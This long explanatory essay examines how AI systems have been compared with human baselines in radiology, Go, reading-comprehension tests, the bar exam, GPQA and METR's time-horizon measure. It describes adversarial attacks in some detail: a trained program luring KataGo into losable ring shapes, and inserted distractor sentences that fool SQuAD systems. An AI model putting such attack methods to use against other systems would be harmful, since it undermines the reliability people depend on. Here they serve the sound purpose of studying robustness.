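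The forecast may also have influenced who entered the profession. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement could discourage medical students and worsen the shortage. In The New Republic, a doctor in the second year of specialist training recalled being an undergraduate when Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. These accounts show that future doctors heard the warning, but not how many chose another specialty because of it. Radiology remains one of the most competitive fields for American trainees, and hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. But the number of places reflects what hospitals want, and could rise even if students were losing interest.

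If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage would have taken several years to appear. Radiology training in the United States often takes five or six years after medical school, so the first missing group would have been due to qualify in about 2021 or 2022, when caseloads were already rising. At the current rate, each further year without new trainees would have meant up to 1,200 fewer radiologists. Even if the programmes had restarted as soon as the shortage became obvious, they would have produced no new specialists until about 2027.

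## Go: a superhuman result that held, and its effect on national strategy

Hinton overestimated how soon AI would take over reading scans, whereas experts on the board game Go underestimated how soon it would beat the best players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told Wired magazine that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

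Both men were judging by weaker programs. Coulom knew programs that searched possible moves without deep neural networks. Lee had seen AlphaGo's October 2015 games against the European champion, but the program improved over the next five months. In May 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

### Playing the machine directly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture stones by filling every empty point next to them. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to write an answer key. The human baseline is a named person playing at full effort under agreed conditions. DeepMind wanted to show that AlphaGo was better at Go, and the match tested that directly.

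Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators on the second game agreed almost unanimously that no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Experts grading the moves one by one might well have marked it as an error, but AlphaGo won the game.

Five games are still a small sample. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had a 19 percent chance (6/32) of winning at least four. Results from later programs are better evidence. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, which an evenly matched player would do about once in a million attempts. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo, a free program published in 2019, then beat ELF OpenGo.

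Games between machines can also measure how far the machines are ahead of people, which a grandmaster who keeps losing to them can't easily judge. According to Manheim, such games showed that chess programs did not pull far ahead of the best human players until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Human players have improved too, partly by studying Go programs. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lee described the gap between himself and today's best player, Shin Jin-seo, as the distance between heaven and earth. Shin had played a three-game series against KataGo that July. He resigned the first game after 245 moves (Yi, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년*) but won the series, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Three games are too few to overturn ten years of results, and a fair comparison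 with 2016 would also require even terms, with no handicap stones for Shin and no limit on KataGo's usual search.

### South Korea's fund and China's plan

South Korea reacted within days of Lee's defeat. President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for the country's AI industry by 2020, and said that Koreans were "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* described the money as largely a response to the match. The science ministry also set out a strategy for the AI industry in response to public attention, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*

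The link between the test result and the policy is unusually clear because the president herself named the match. Even so, officials can hardly have designed a programme of that size in a few days, so some of it was probably already under discussion. The money did not put South Korea in the lead. Analysts in a later South China Morning Post article, *Now it's personal*, thought the country's innovators were far behind and would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States.

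Go's effect on China's strategy is better known but less certain. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. The newspaper did not name them, as Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* noted. According to Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race.

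Commentators soon stated the claim as fact. Four days after the plan's release, Clark (2017) wrote in *Import AI Issue 52* that AlphaGo "was China's Sputnik moment". The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* applied the phrase to Ke's defeat, which it said had "spurred China into a concerted, state-directed effort". An article published by the Asia Society noted that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game.

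The plan cannot have originated with Ke's defeat, because work on it had already begun. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting on 1 September 2016 at which experts discussed a strategy for leading the world in AI by 2030. The science ministry had already commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draw up the strategy. The table also includes dates from Ding and the China Justice Observer (2017).

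| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China launches "Internet Plus", an initiative closely tied to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Government agencies release a robotics plan for 2016 to 2020 |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | Experts meet to plan the 2030 AI strategy |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject |
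| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the AI plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th |

Lee's defeat came early enough to have influenced the drafting, but some of the work was older. The agencies released the robotics plan a month after the match, so they must have written much of it beforehand. Any immediate rethink the match prompted had not put AI on the list of megaprojects four months later. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning started with the 2017 document.

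Specialists who translated the plan explained it without reference to Go. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), they traced the plan to China's tradition of central planning and to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. They also pointed to domestic problems that officials hoped AI would ease, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

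Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued for a national programme in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He later headed the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Pan cited AlphaGo's 4–1 win as a breakthrough that had raised expectations, but he gave more space to sensors, big data and demand from cities and factories. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people's general intelligence within 60 years, and he did not treat AlphaGo as a sign that general AI was close.

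Pan's evidence for AI's practical benefits was weaker. He wrote that DeepMind's software had saved "hundreds of billions of dollars" in Google's data centres, which is more than the company earned in a year. The Go score was accurate, but it wasn't evidence of how much AI would save a power station or a hospital.

Lee's defeat most likely made AI a higher priority in Beijing and sped up work that ministries, cities and companies had already begun. It is hard to say how much the defeat sped up this work, because the most direct testimony comes from two anonymous advisers.

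### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that outplays every professional could still lose to a much weaker opponent. They chose KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

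The team trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning ahead, but had no access to the network's weights. It began with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, but only because of a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

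They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of 50 games against the original version with 10 million visits per move, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 60 to 84 percent. At that setting, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

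The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often collapsing only one move before the capture. A person would see the danger much earlier. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet even amateurs easily beat the attacker. A ranking built from chains of matches assumes that such circular results are rare.

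People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several programs, so Shin was not the first human to defeat KataGo, as PC Gamer reported in 2026.

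### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began having it play 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it found a slightly different ring that worked.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and a more thorough one, in which attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The table shows how often new or retrained attackers won.

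| Repair to KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but none made it safe from attack. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the computing that went into training the defender. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

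Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness by replacing it with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The researchers now suspect the cause is self-play training, in which the opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

### Average strength and worst-case reliability

A program's average performance is its chance of beating each opponent, weighted by the share of its games played against that opponent. Its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of beating any one opponent. KataGo's average against professionals playing ordinary Go is close to 100 percent, but the original version, at 4,096 visits, won less than 3 percent of its games against the ring attacker.

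KataGo's average depends on who plays against it. Once instructions for the ring attack had spread, anyone could use it, and KataGo's average could fall without any change to KataGo. Opponents can cause this kind of distribution shift on purpose.

A health service buying software to read mammograms mostly needs to know its average performance on the service's own patients, with separate results for smaller groups, because tumours don't change to evade the software. For a bank buying a fraud detector, high average accuracy on last year's payments offers limited protection, because a thief who finds one kind of payment that the detector misses can keep using it. Self-driving cars need evidence of both average performance and resistance to deliberate interference. Manheim considers them superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, but a regulator couldn't learn from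 that average what happens when somebody tampers with a road sign.

Worst-case reliability is much harder to prove, because a failed search for attacks shows only that the testers found none with the time and computing they had. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much computing an attacker needs, and a regulator could similarly ask how hard testers had tried. Years of ordinary use are a poor substitute for deliberate testing. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it in 2022.

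## Language tests and professional exams, and the charts that carried them

In AlphaGo's match, the human baseline was one of the world's best players trying to win. Less than two years later, in January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that AI had outscored people at reading comprehension. The human baseline for that test came from online workers who earned about six cents an answer. Later charts showed that result beside those for ImageNet and Switchboard, with a single line for human performance.

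### The human score on SQuAD

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a string of words in the paragraph, so a reader or a program only has to mark where it starts and stops. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

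Crowd workers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers. For the questions reserved for testing, the researchers asked at least two more workers to highlight an answer. They paid $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes. They calculated the human score by marking the second answer to each question against the others, so it measures how closely hurried workers agreed on which words to highlight.

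SQuAD has two scoring rules. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to one in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1, the measure also used for CheXNet, gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a worker highlights "monsoon trough". The worker's two words match two of the key's four, excluding "the", so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and exact match is zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between workers were harmless in this way. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives another example, in which one worker placed the Scottish Parliament in "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building".

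Systems could predict the wording of the answer key more easily than the workers could, because they trained on questions from 80 percent of the articles, while the workers got no feedback on their answers. A system's answer could also match any of the three or more answers in the key. The human answer was itself taken from the key, so it had one fewer to match.

### Two companies pass the exact-match score

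Stanford University publishes a leaderboard for SQuAD. The table shows the percentage scores of humans and a few of the systems on version 1.1 of the test.

| Entry | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 2016 | 82.30 | 91.22 |
| Microsoft, r-net+ | 3 January 2018 | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| Alibaba, SLQA+ | 5 January 2018 | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| Microsoft, nlnet | 26 September 2018 | 85.95 | 91.68 |
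| Google and Carnegie Mellon, XLNet | 21 May 2019 | 89.90 | 95.08 |
| LG, ANNA | 24 July 2021 | 90.62 | 95.72 |

Both January entries beat the workers on exact match but trailed them by more than 2.5 points on F1. No system passed the human F1 score until late September. The announcements therefore relied on exact match, the measure that penalises people more for highlighting a word too many or too few.

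The leads were also tiny. On a test set of 9,533 questions, Alibaba's system was ahead by about 13 questions and Microsoft's by about 33. The human exact-match score has a sampling error of about 0.8 points either way, more than twice Microsoft's lead.

Some researchers were careful about the comparison with humans. Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia said that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. According to Full Fact, Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, pointed out that elementary school reading tests are harder than SQuAD. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing specialist at Bar-Ilan University, told reporters that the human score was meant to assess the dataset's quality, not people's abilities.

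In a Bloomberg report that Fortune published as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), Alibaba's Luo Si said that the technology could reduce the need for human input "in an unprecedented way", with uses that included answering patients' medical questions. The World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018) attributed the score from workers' pooled answers to "a human participant". Beijing Review's *Reading Between the Lines* said that the breakthrough could have a major impact on employment worldwide.

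Passing the human score made little difference to what Alibaba could do with the technology. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's own account, reports that Alibaba had already used the underlying methods for several years to answer customers' questions during its annual shopping festival.

### Distracting sentences and unfamiliar passages

Six months before the announcements, Jia and Liang (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that adding one sentence to a paragraph could make SQuAD systems answer incorrectly. One paragraph in the test names John Elway as the quarterback who won a Super Bowl at age 38. To the end of it, they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that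 had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

Software produced most of these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and other words in the question with similar ones, chose a fake answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. When Jia and Liang used the most damaging of up to five such sentences for each question, the average F1 score of 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36.

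People's F1 score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because picking the worst of five sets of human answers also picks up ordinary slips. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people lost only 3.4 points, while the 16 systems fell to an average of about 46. Neither January entry was among the 16, so the experiment doesn't show how those two would have done.

A later study used ordinary text instead of traps. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's procedure to build four new test sets from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. They ran more than 100 systems on these sets. They also took the tests themselves, after practising on 500 questions and checking their answers against the key. The table gives F1 scores for the researchers and three of the systems.

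| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia passages | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |

With practice and feedback, people scored about 4 points above the leaderboard's human F1. Systems matched these better-prepared readers on the original test in May 2019, 16 months after the announcements, but only on Wikipedia passages. On Amazon reviews, the average system scored 17.4 points lower than on Wikipedia, while the researchers scored 3.0 points lower. Some systems trained on several question-answering datasets did better on the unfamiliar passages, but still worse than the researchers.

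As in the five-person ImageNet study, the researchers set this baseline themselves. They were graduate students and postdocs who knew the SQuAD dataset well, and few readers of product reviews would prepare as they did. But their familiarity with SQuAD can't easily explain why they scored about the same on every kind of text.

Published human F1 scores on SQuAD therefore range from 80.7 to 95.1. *NewsQA* (2016), which used a different method to measure human performance, reported the lowest score, and Miller and colleagues reported the highest. Alibaba's January score of 88.6 falls between the two.

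### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Researchers responded to high scores by making harder tests. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, required systems to recognise when a question couldn't be answered from the accompanying paragraph, and added more than 50,000 such questions. The best system initially had an F1 score of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. Systems passed the human score ten months later.

AI systems passed the human baseline even faster on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks. GLUE had no overall human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. These workers averaged 87.1. On 24 May 2019 the best system's score was 83.9, and people were clearly ahead on six of the nine tasks. By early July, about six weeks later, a system had reached 88.4.

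Nangia and Bowman had called their figure a conservative estimate, meaning that better-trained people would probably score higher. Systems also scored well below people on a separate set of GLUE questions, which experts had written to test particular features of language. *SuperGLUE* reported scores of 0.42 for systems and 0.80 for people, where 1 is perfect, and noted that on some features systems did no better than guessing.

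When the language test SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in 2019, people scored nearly 20 points higher than the best system, according to VentureBeat. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored 89.9, just above the human average of 89.8, and that several copies of the model combined had scored 90.3. A Google system passed the human average at about the same time. Microsoft called its result a milestone toward general AI, but added that the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language, because people can combine familiar skills to solve a new task with little or no demonstration.

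Declerck and colleagues later compared the best five systems with people task by task. People trailed at least one system on six of the ten tasks but led on the other four, including judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers also noted that ChatGPT, which had not been trained specifically for these tasks, did much worse than the specialised systems. It scored 58 on a test of cause and effect, against 100 for people and more than 99 for the best specialised system. Yet ChatGPT could write letters, explain code and hold a conversation, which those systems could not, so SuperGLUE was a poor guide to which system would be more useful outside the test.

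### A single line for human performance

By early 2018, news reports had begun to present these results as a series. An article in HeraldNet listed image recognition in 2015, speech recognition in 2017 and most recently reading. It also said that machines were "still easily tricked", a caveat that a chart of the same results can leave out.

The best-known version of the chart comes from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper by Douwe Kiela and others that proposed tests in which people keep writing new questions meant to make the latest models fail. Its opening figure plots scores over time on several benchmarks, including ImageNet, Switchboard, SQuAD and GLUE, rescaled so that the first system's score is −1 and the human score is 0. The caption describes the figure as showing benchmark saturation. *Dynabench* warns that models that do better than people "according to the narrow criteria used to define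 human performance" still fail on simple examples and in real use.

Our World in Data, a widely cited website of charts on global problems, redrew the figure with the first score at −100. Its new title was about how rapidly the language and image recognition capabilities of AI systems had improved, which changed the subject from how long tests last to what AI can do. In May 2024, an updated version of the chart reached governments in the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report, prepared for a summit in Seoul. The updated chart included newer tests such as GPQA and, according to its caption, many models had surpassed human-level performance.

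The zero line in such a chart represents human performance, which was measured using one practised annotator for ImageNet, paid transcribers for Switchboard, hurried crowd workers for SQuAD and briefly trained non-experts for GLUE. The tests also use different measures, including error rates, F1 and averages of several scores, and the rescaling hides these differences.

Rescaling affects how large a lead looks. If *s* is a system's score, *h* the human score and *s*₀ the score of the first system, the *Dynabench* figure plots

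(*s* − *h*) / (*h* − *s*₀)

The *SuperGLUE* paper instead divides each GLUE score by the human score, so the human score becomes 1. The next table applies both methods to scores given above, with 70.0 as the first GLUE score and 67.7 as the first SQuAD score.

| Score | Human score used | Divided by human score | First score −1, human 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE at launch, 70.0 | 87.1 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
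| GLUE, July 2019, 88.4 | 87.1 | 1.01 | +0.08 |
| SQuAD F1, Alibaba, 88.6 | 91.2 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| SQuAD F1, XLNet, 95.1 | 91.2 | 1.04 | +0.16 |
| SQuAD F1, XLNet, 95.1 | 95.1 (Miller and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GLUE's starting point appears 20 percent below human performance on one scale and one unit below it on the other. XLNet's lead over people is four times as large on the second scale as on the first, and it disappears if the human baseline comes from trained readers instead of crowd workers. None of these ways of drawing the chart is wrong, but a reader who sees only the curve can't work out how it would look under the others.

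Stanford's AI Index, which had also reported Microsoft's speech result, changed the description of the people tested as well. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says SQuAD's human score came from people who read articles and answered "multiple-choice questions", but SQuAD has no answer choices. The description suggests students sitting an exam, when the score came from workers highlighting text. Because the AI Index used F1, it also dated the point at which models passed the human score to September 2018, eight months after the press had announced it. Later editions plotted many benchmarks together as percentages of a human baseline.

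These charts are much better evidence of how quickly researchers use up tests. Counting from the first score plotted in the AI Index, systems took 25 months to pass the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 and ten months on SQuAD 2.0. They took a little over a year to pass the human score on GLUE and about 20 months on SuperGLUE. Using a different group of people to set the human scores might have moved any of these dates by a year or so, but systems would still have passed all four quickly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that scores on many other new language benchmarks also approached the ceiling quickly, although scores on some tests stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

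Researchers can measure a benchmark's saturation without a human score by using the gap between the best and fifth-best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an index of exp(−*R*²), where *R* is that gap adjusted for the size of the test. If *R* is 0.3, the index is 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. If *R* is 2, the index is 0.02, and the test still separates the leading models well. An official who wants to know whether a benchmark can still track progress would learn more from this index than from a line marked "human".

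### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. The public could understand this claim more easily than a score on SuperGLUE, because the bar exam is used to decide who may practise law in the United States, and thousands of people sit it every year under the same conditions.

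The Uniform Bar Exam has a maximum score of 400. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, 30 percent from six essays, and 20 percent from two practical tasks such as drafting a memo. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298. States set their own pass marks, and all were well below 298.

The percentile for a score of 298 depends on which group of test-takers it is compared with. The exam takes place every July and February. Most law graduates take it in July, soon after finishing their degree, and many who fail try again in February. The February group therefore includes a large share of people who have already failed, and they tend to score lower, so 298 is a higher percentile in February than in July.

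Eric Martínez, then a researcher at MIT, examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that approximate conversions from February exams in Illinois put GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile. He then estimated its percentile among other groups of test-takers.

| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|
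| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July test takers in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. GPT-4 scored above the pass mark, so it beat everyone who failed. If a share *p* of first-time takers pass and GPT-4 beats 48 percent of those who pass, it beats (1 − *p*) + 0.48*p* of the whole group. Setting that equal to 0.62 gives a pass rate of about 73 percent, which is realistic for first-time takers.

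The last row is the most relevant to a client choosing a lawyer, because every practising lawyer has passed the bar exam. In that row, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the written part, which is closest to what lawyers do. Martínez also found problems with how the essays were graded, so the essay percentiles are uncertain, but he was able to reproduce the multiple-choice score.

He also found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when he gave it worked examples and had it reason step by step than when he used a plain prompt. The test at launch may therefore have understated what the model could do, even though the percentile overstated its rank.

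The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam has held up better than the claim that it scored in the top 10 percent, and at least one senior official repeated the claim that it passed. In his year-end report for 2023, John Roberts, the chief justice of the United States, wrote that AI could apparently earn Bs on law school assignments and "even pass the bar exam". He then discussed how AI might change legal work, expecting that human judges would remain, and none of his points depended on the percentile.

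Other people drew larger conclusions from exam results. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalled that many had expected AI to replace lawyers soon, although lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender worried that people would treat exam results as credentials. She said that someone who hears that a model passed a medical licensing exam may decide to ask it a medical question.

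*AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, an article republished by the University of Sydney, argues that a good bar exam score predicts competence in a person because people who have learned enough law to pass can usually apply it. A model may answer the questions without being able to calm a nervous client or judge an ambiguous situation. The article concludes that an AI's score measures only its performance on the exam.

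A model that correctly answers hundreds of legal exam questions it hasn't seen before can probably answer many similar ones, which is useful to a lawyer or to someone who can't afford one. The exam gives much less information about the rest of a lawyer's job. To learn about that, researchers would need to give models and lawyers the same client files and have other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

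Martínez's corrected percentile describes a model from early 2023, and the leading models have improved greatly since then. His finding is a reason to ask which test takers a percentile refers to, but it does not suggest that the models of 2026 write worse essays than most lawyers.

### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

As exam scores rose, companies began to compare their models with experts. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini model had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a test of about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. No group of experts had taken the whole test. MMLU's creators had estimated an expert score of 89.8 percent, partly from the results of high-scoring candidates in the exams that supplied some of the questions. The Markup reports that students had collected the questions from free sources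 online.

GPQA has a much better human baseline. David Rein and colleagues introduced the test in a 2023 paper and described it in the title as "graduate-level" and "Google-proof". Specialists who had doctorates or were working toward them wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they later recognised as clear errors. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34 percent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25 percent.

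Companies usually report results for the Diamond subset, which contains 198 of the questions. Specialists scored 81 percent on it in the original study, but Rein and colleagues had chosen the subset partly because specialists got those questions right. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, who scored about 70 percent. OpenAI's o1 model scored 78 percent, above OpenAI's experts but below the specialists in the original study. OpenAI noted that this did not make o1 more capable than a person with a doctorate in all respects, only better at some problems that such a person would be expected to solve.

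The model also answered questions in three sciences, while each expert answered questions in only one. No single person in either study could have matched the experts' combined score across all three. The result is therefore more impressive as a measure of breadth, but it is weaker evidence of how the model compares with a particular chemist on chemistry.

Anthropic has described its Claude models as having "graduate-level reasoning", which suggests more than a score on multiple-choice questions. The Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses GPQA to illustrate how far a single benchmark can support such a description.

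Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims about a model that scores well on GPQA. The test largely supports the claim that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts wrote the questions and good scores carry over to similar tests. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, since it omits fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. For that claim, they would want evidence from other kinds of reasoning, including logic puzzles and philosophy, and a comparison of scores with results on real graduate exams.

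Their scoring is subjective, as they acknowledge, and it applies only to GPQA. A model might reason well across many fields, and other tests might show it, but the brief concludes that a GPQA score can't establish this by itself.

In the Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined how 445 language-model benchmarks defined what they measured, chose their tasks and supported their conclusions. Words such as "reasoning" and "safety" often had vague or disputed definitions, so two benchmarks could use the same word for different abilities. The reviewers recommended that benchmark developers first define the ability, then choose tasks that represent it and check that other skills, such as following a required answer format, don't determine the score. They did not conclude that models lack these abilities.

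Models have since passed all the human scores described here. In 2020, SQuAD systems exceeded even the trained readers' 95.1 on the original test. By the end of 2025, the best general-purpose models were scoring above 90 percent on GPQA's Diamond questions, well above both groups of experts. The claim that models outperform specialists is now sound for these questions under these conditions.

Newer tests are designed so that models score low at first. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and its creators rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. When the test appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent. Within about a year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3 percent, and later models have scored higher. The first scores therefore reflected the specific weaknesses of those models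 and could not be used to predict how long the weaknesses would last.

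## Software tasks and forecasts of automated AI research

Exam scores are capped at 100 percent and give employers little idea of how much work a model could take over. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring models in human working time instead. Forecasters have since used METR's chart of these measurements to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research without people.

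### A score in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

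METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six attempts at each. It then fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

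Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and *b* is 0.6. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5. The model therefore has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes people about two hours, one fifth of its 50 percent horizon. For a 99 percent chance, the same formula gives about three minutes. METR publishes 80 percent horizons but not 99 percent horizons. Estimating the latter would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimates a lot.

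The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whose hours

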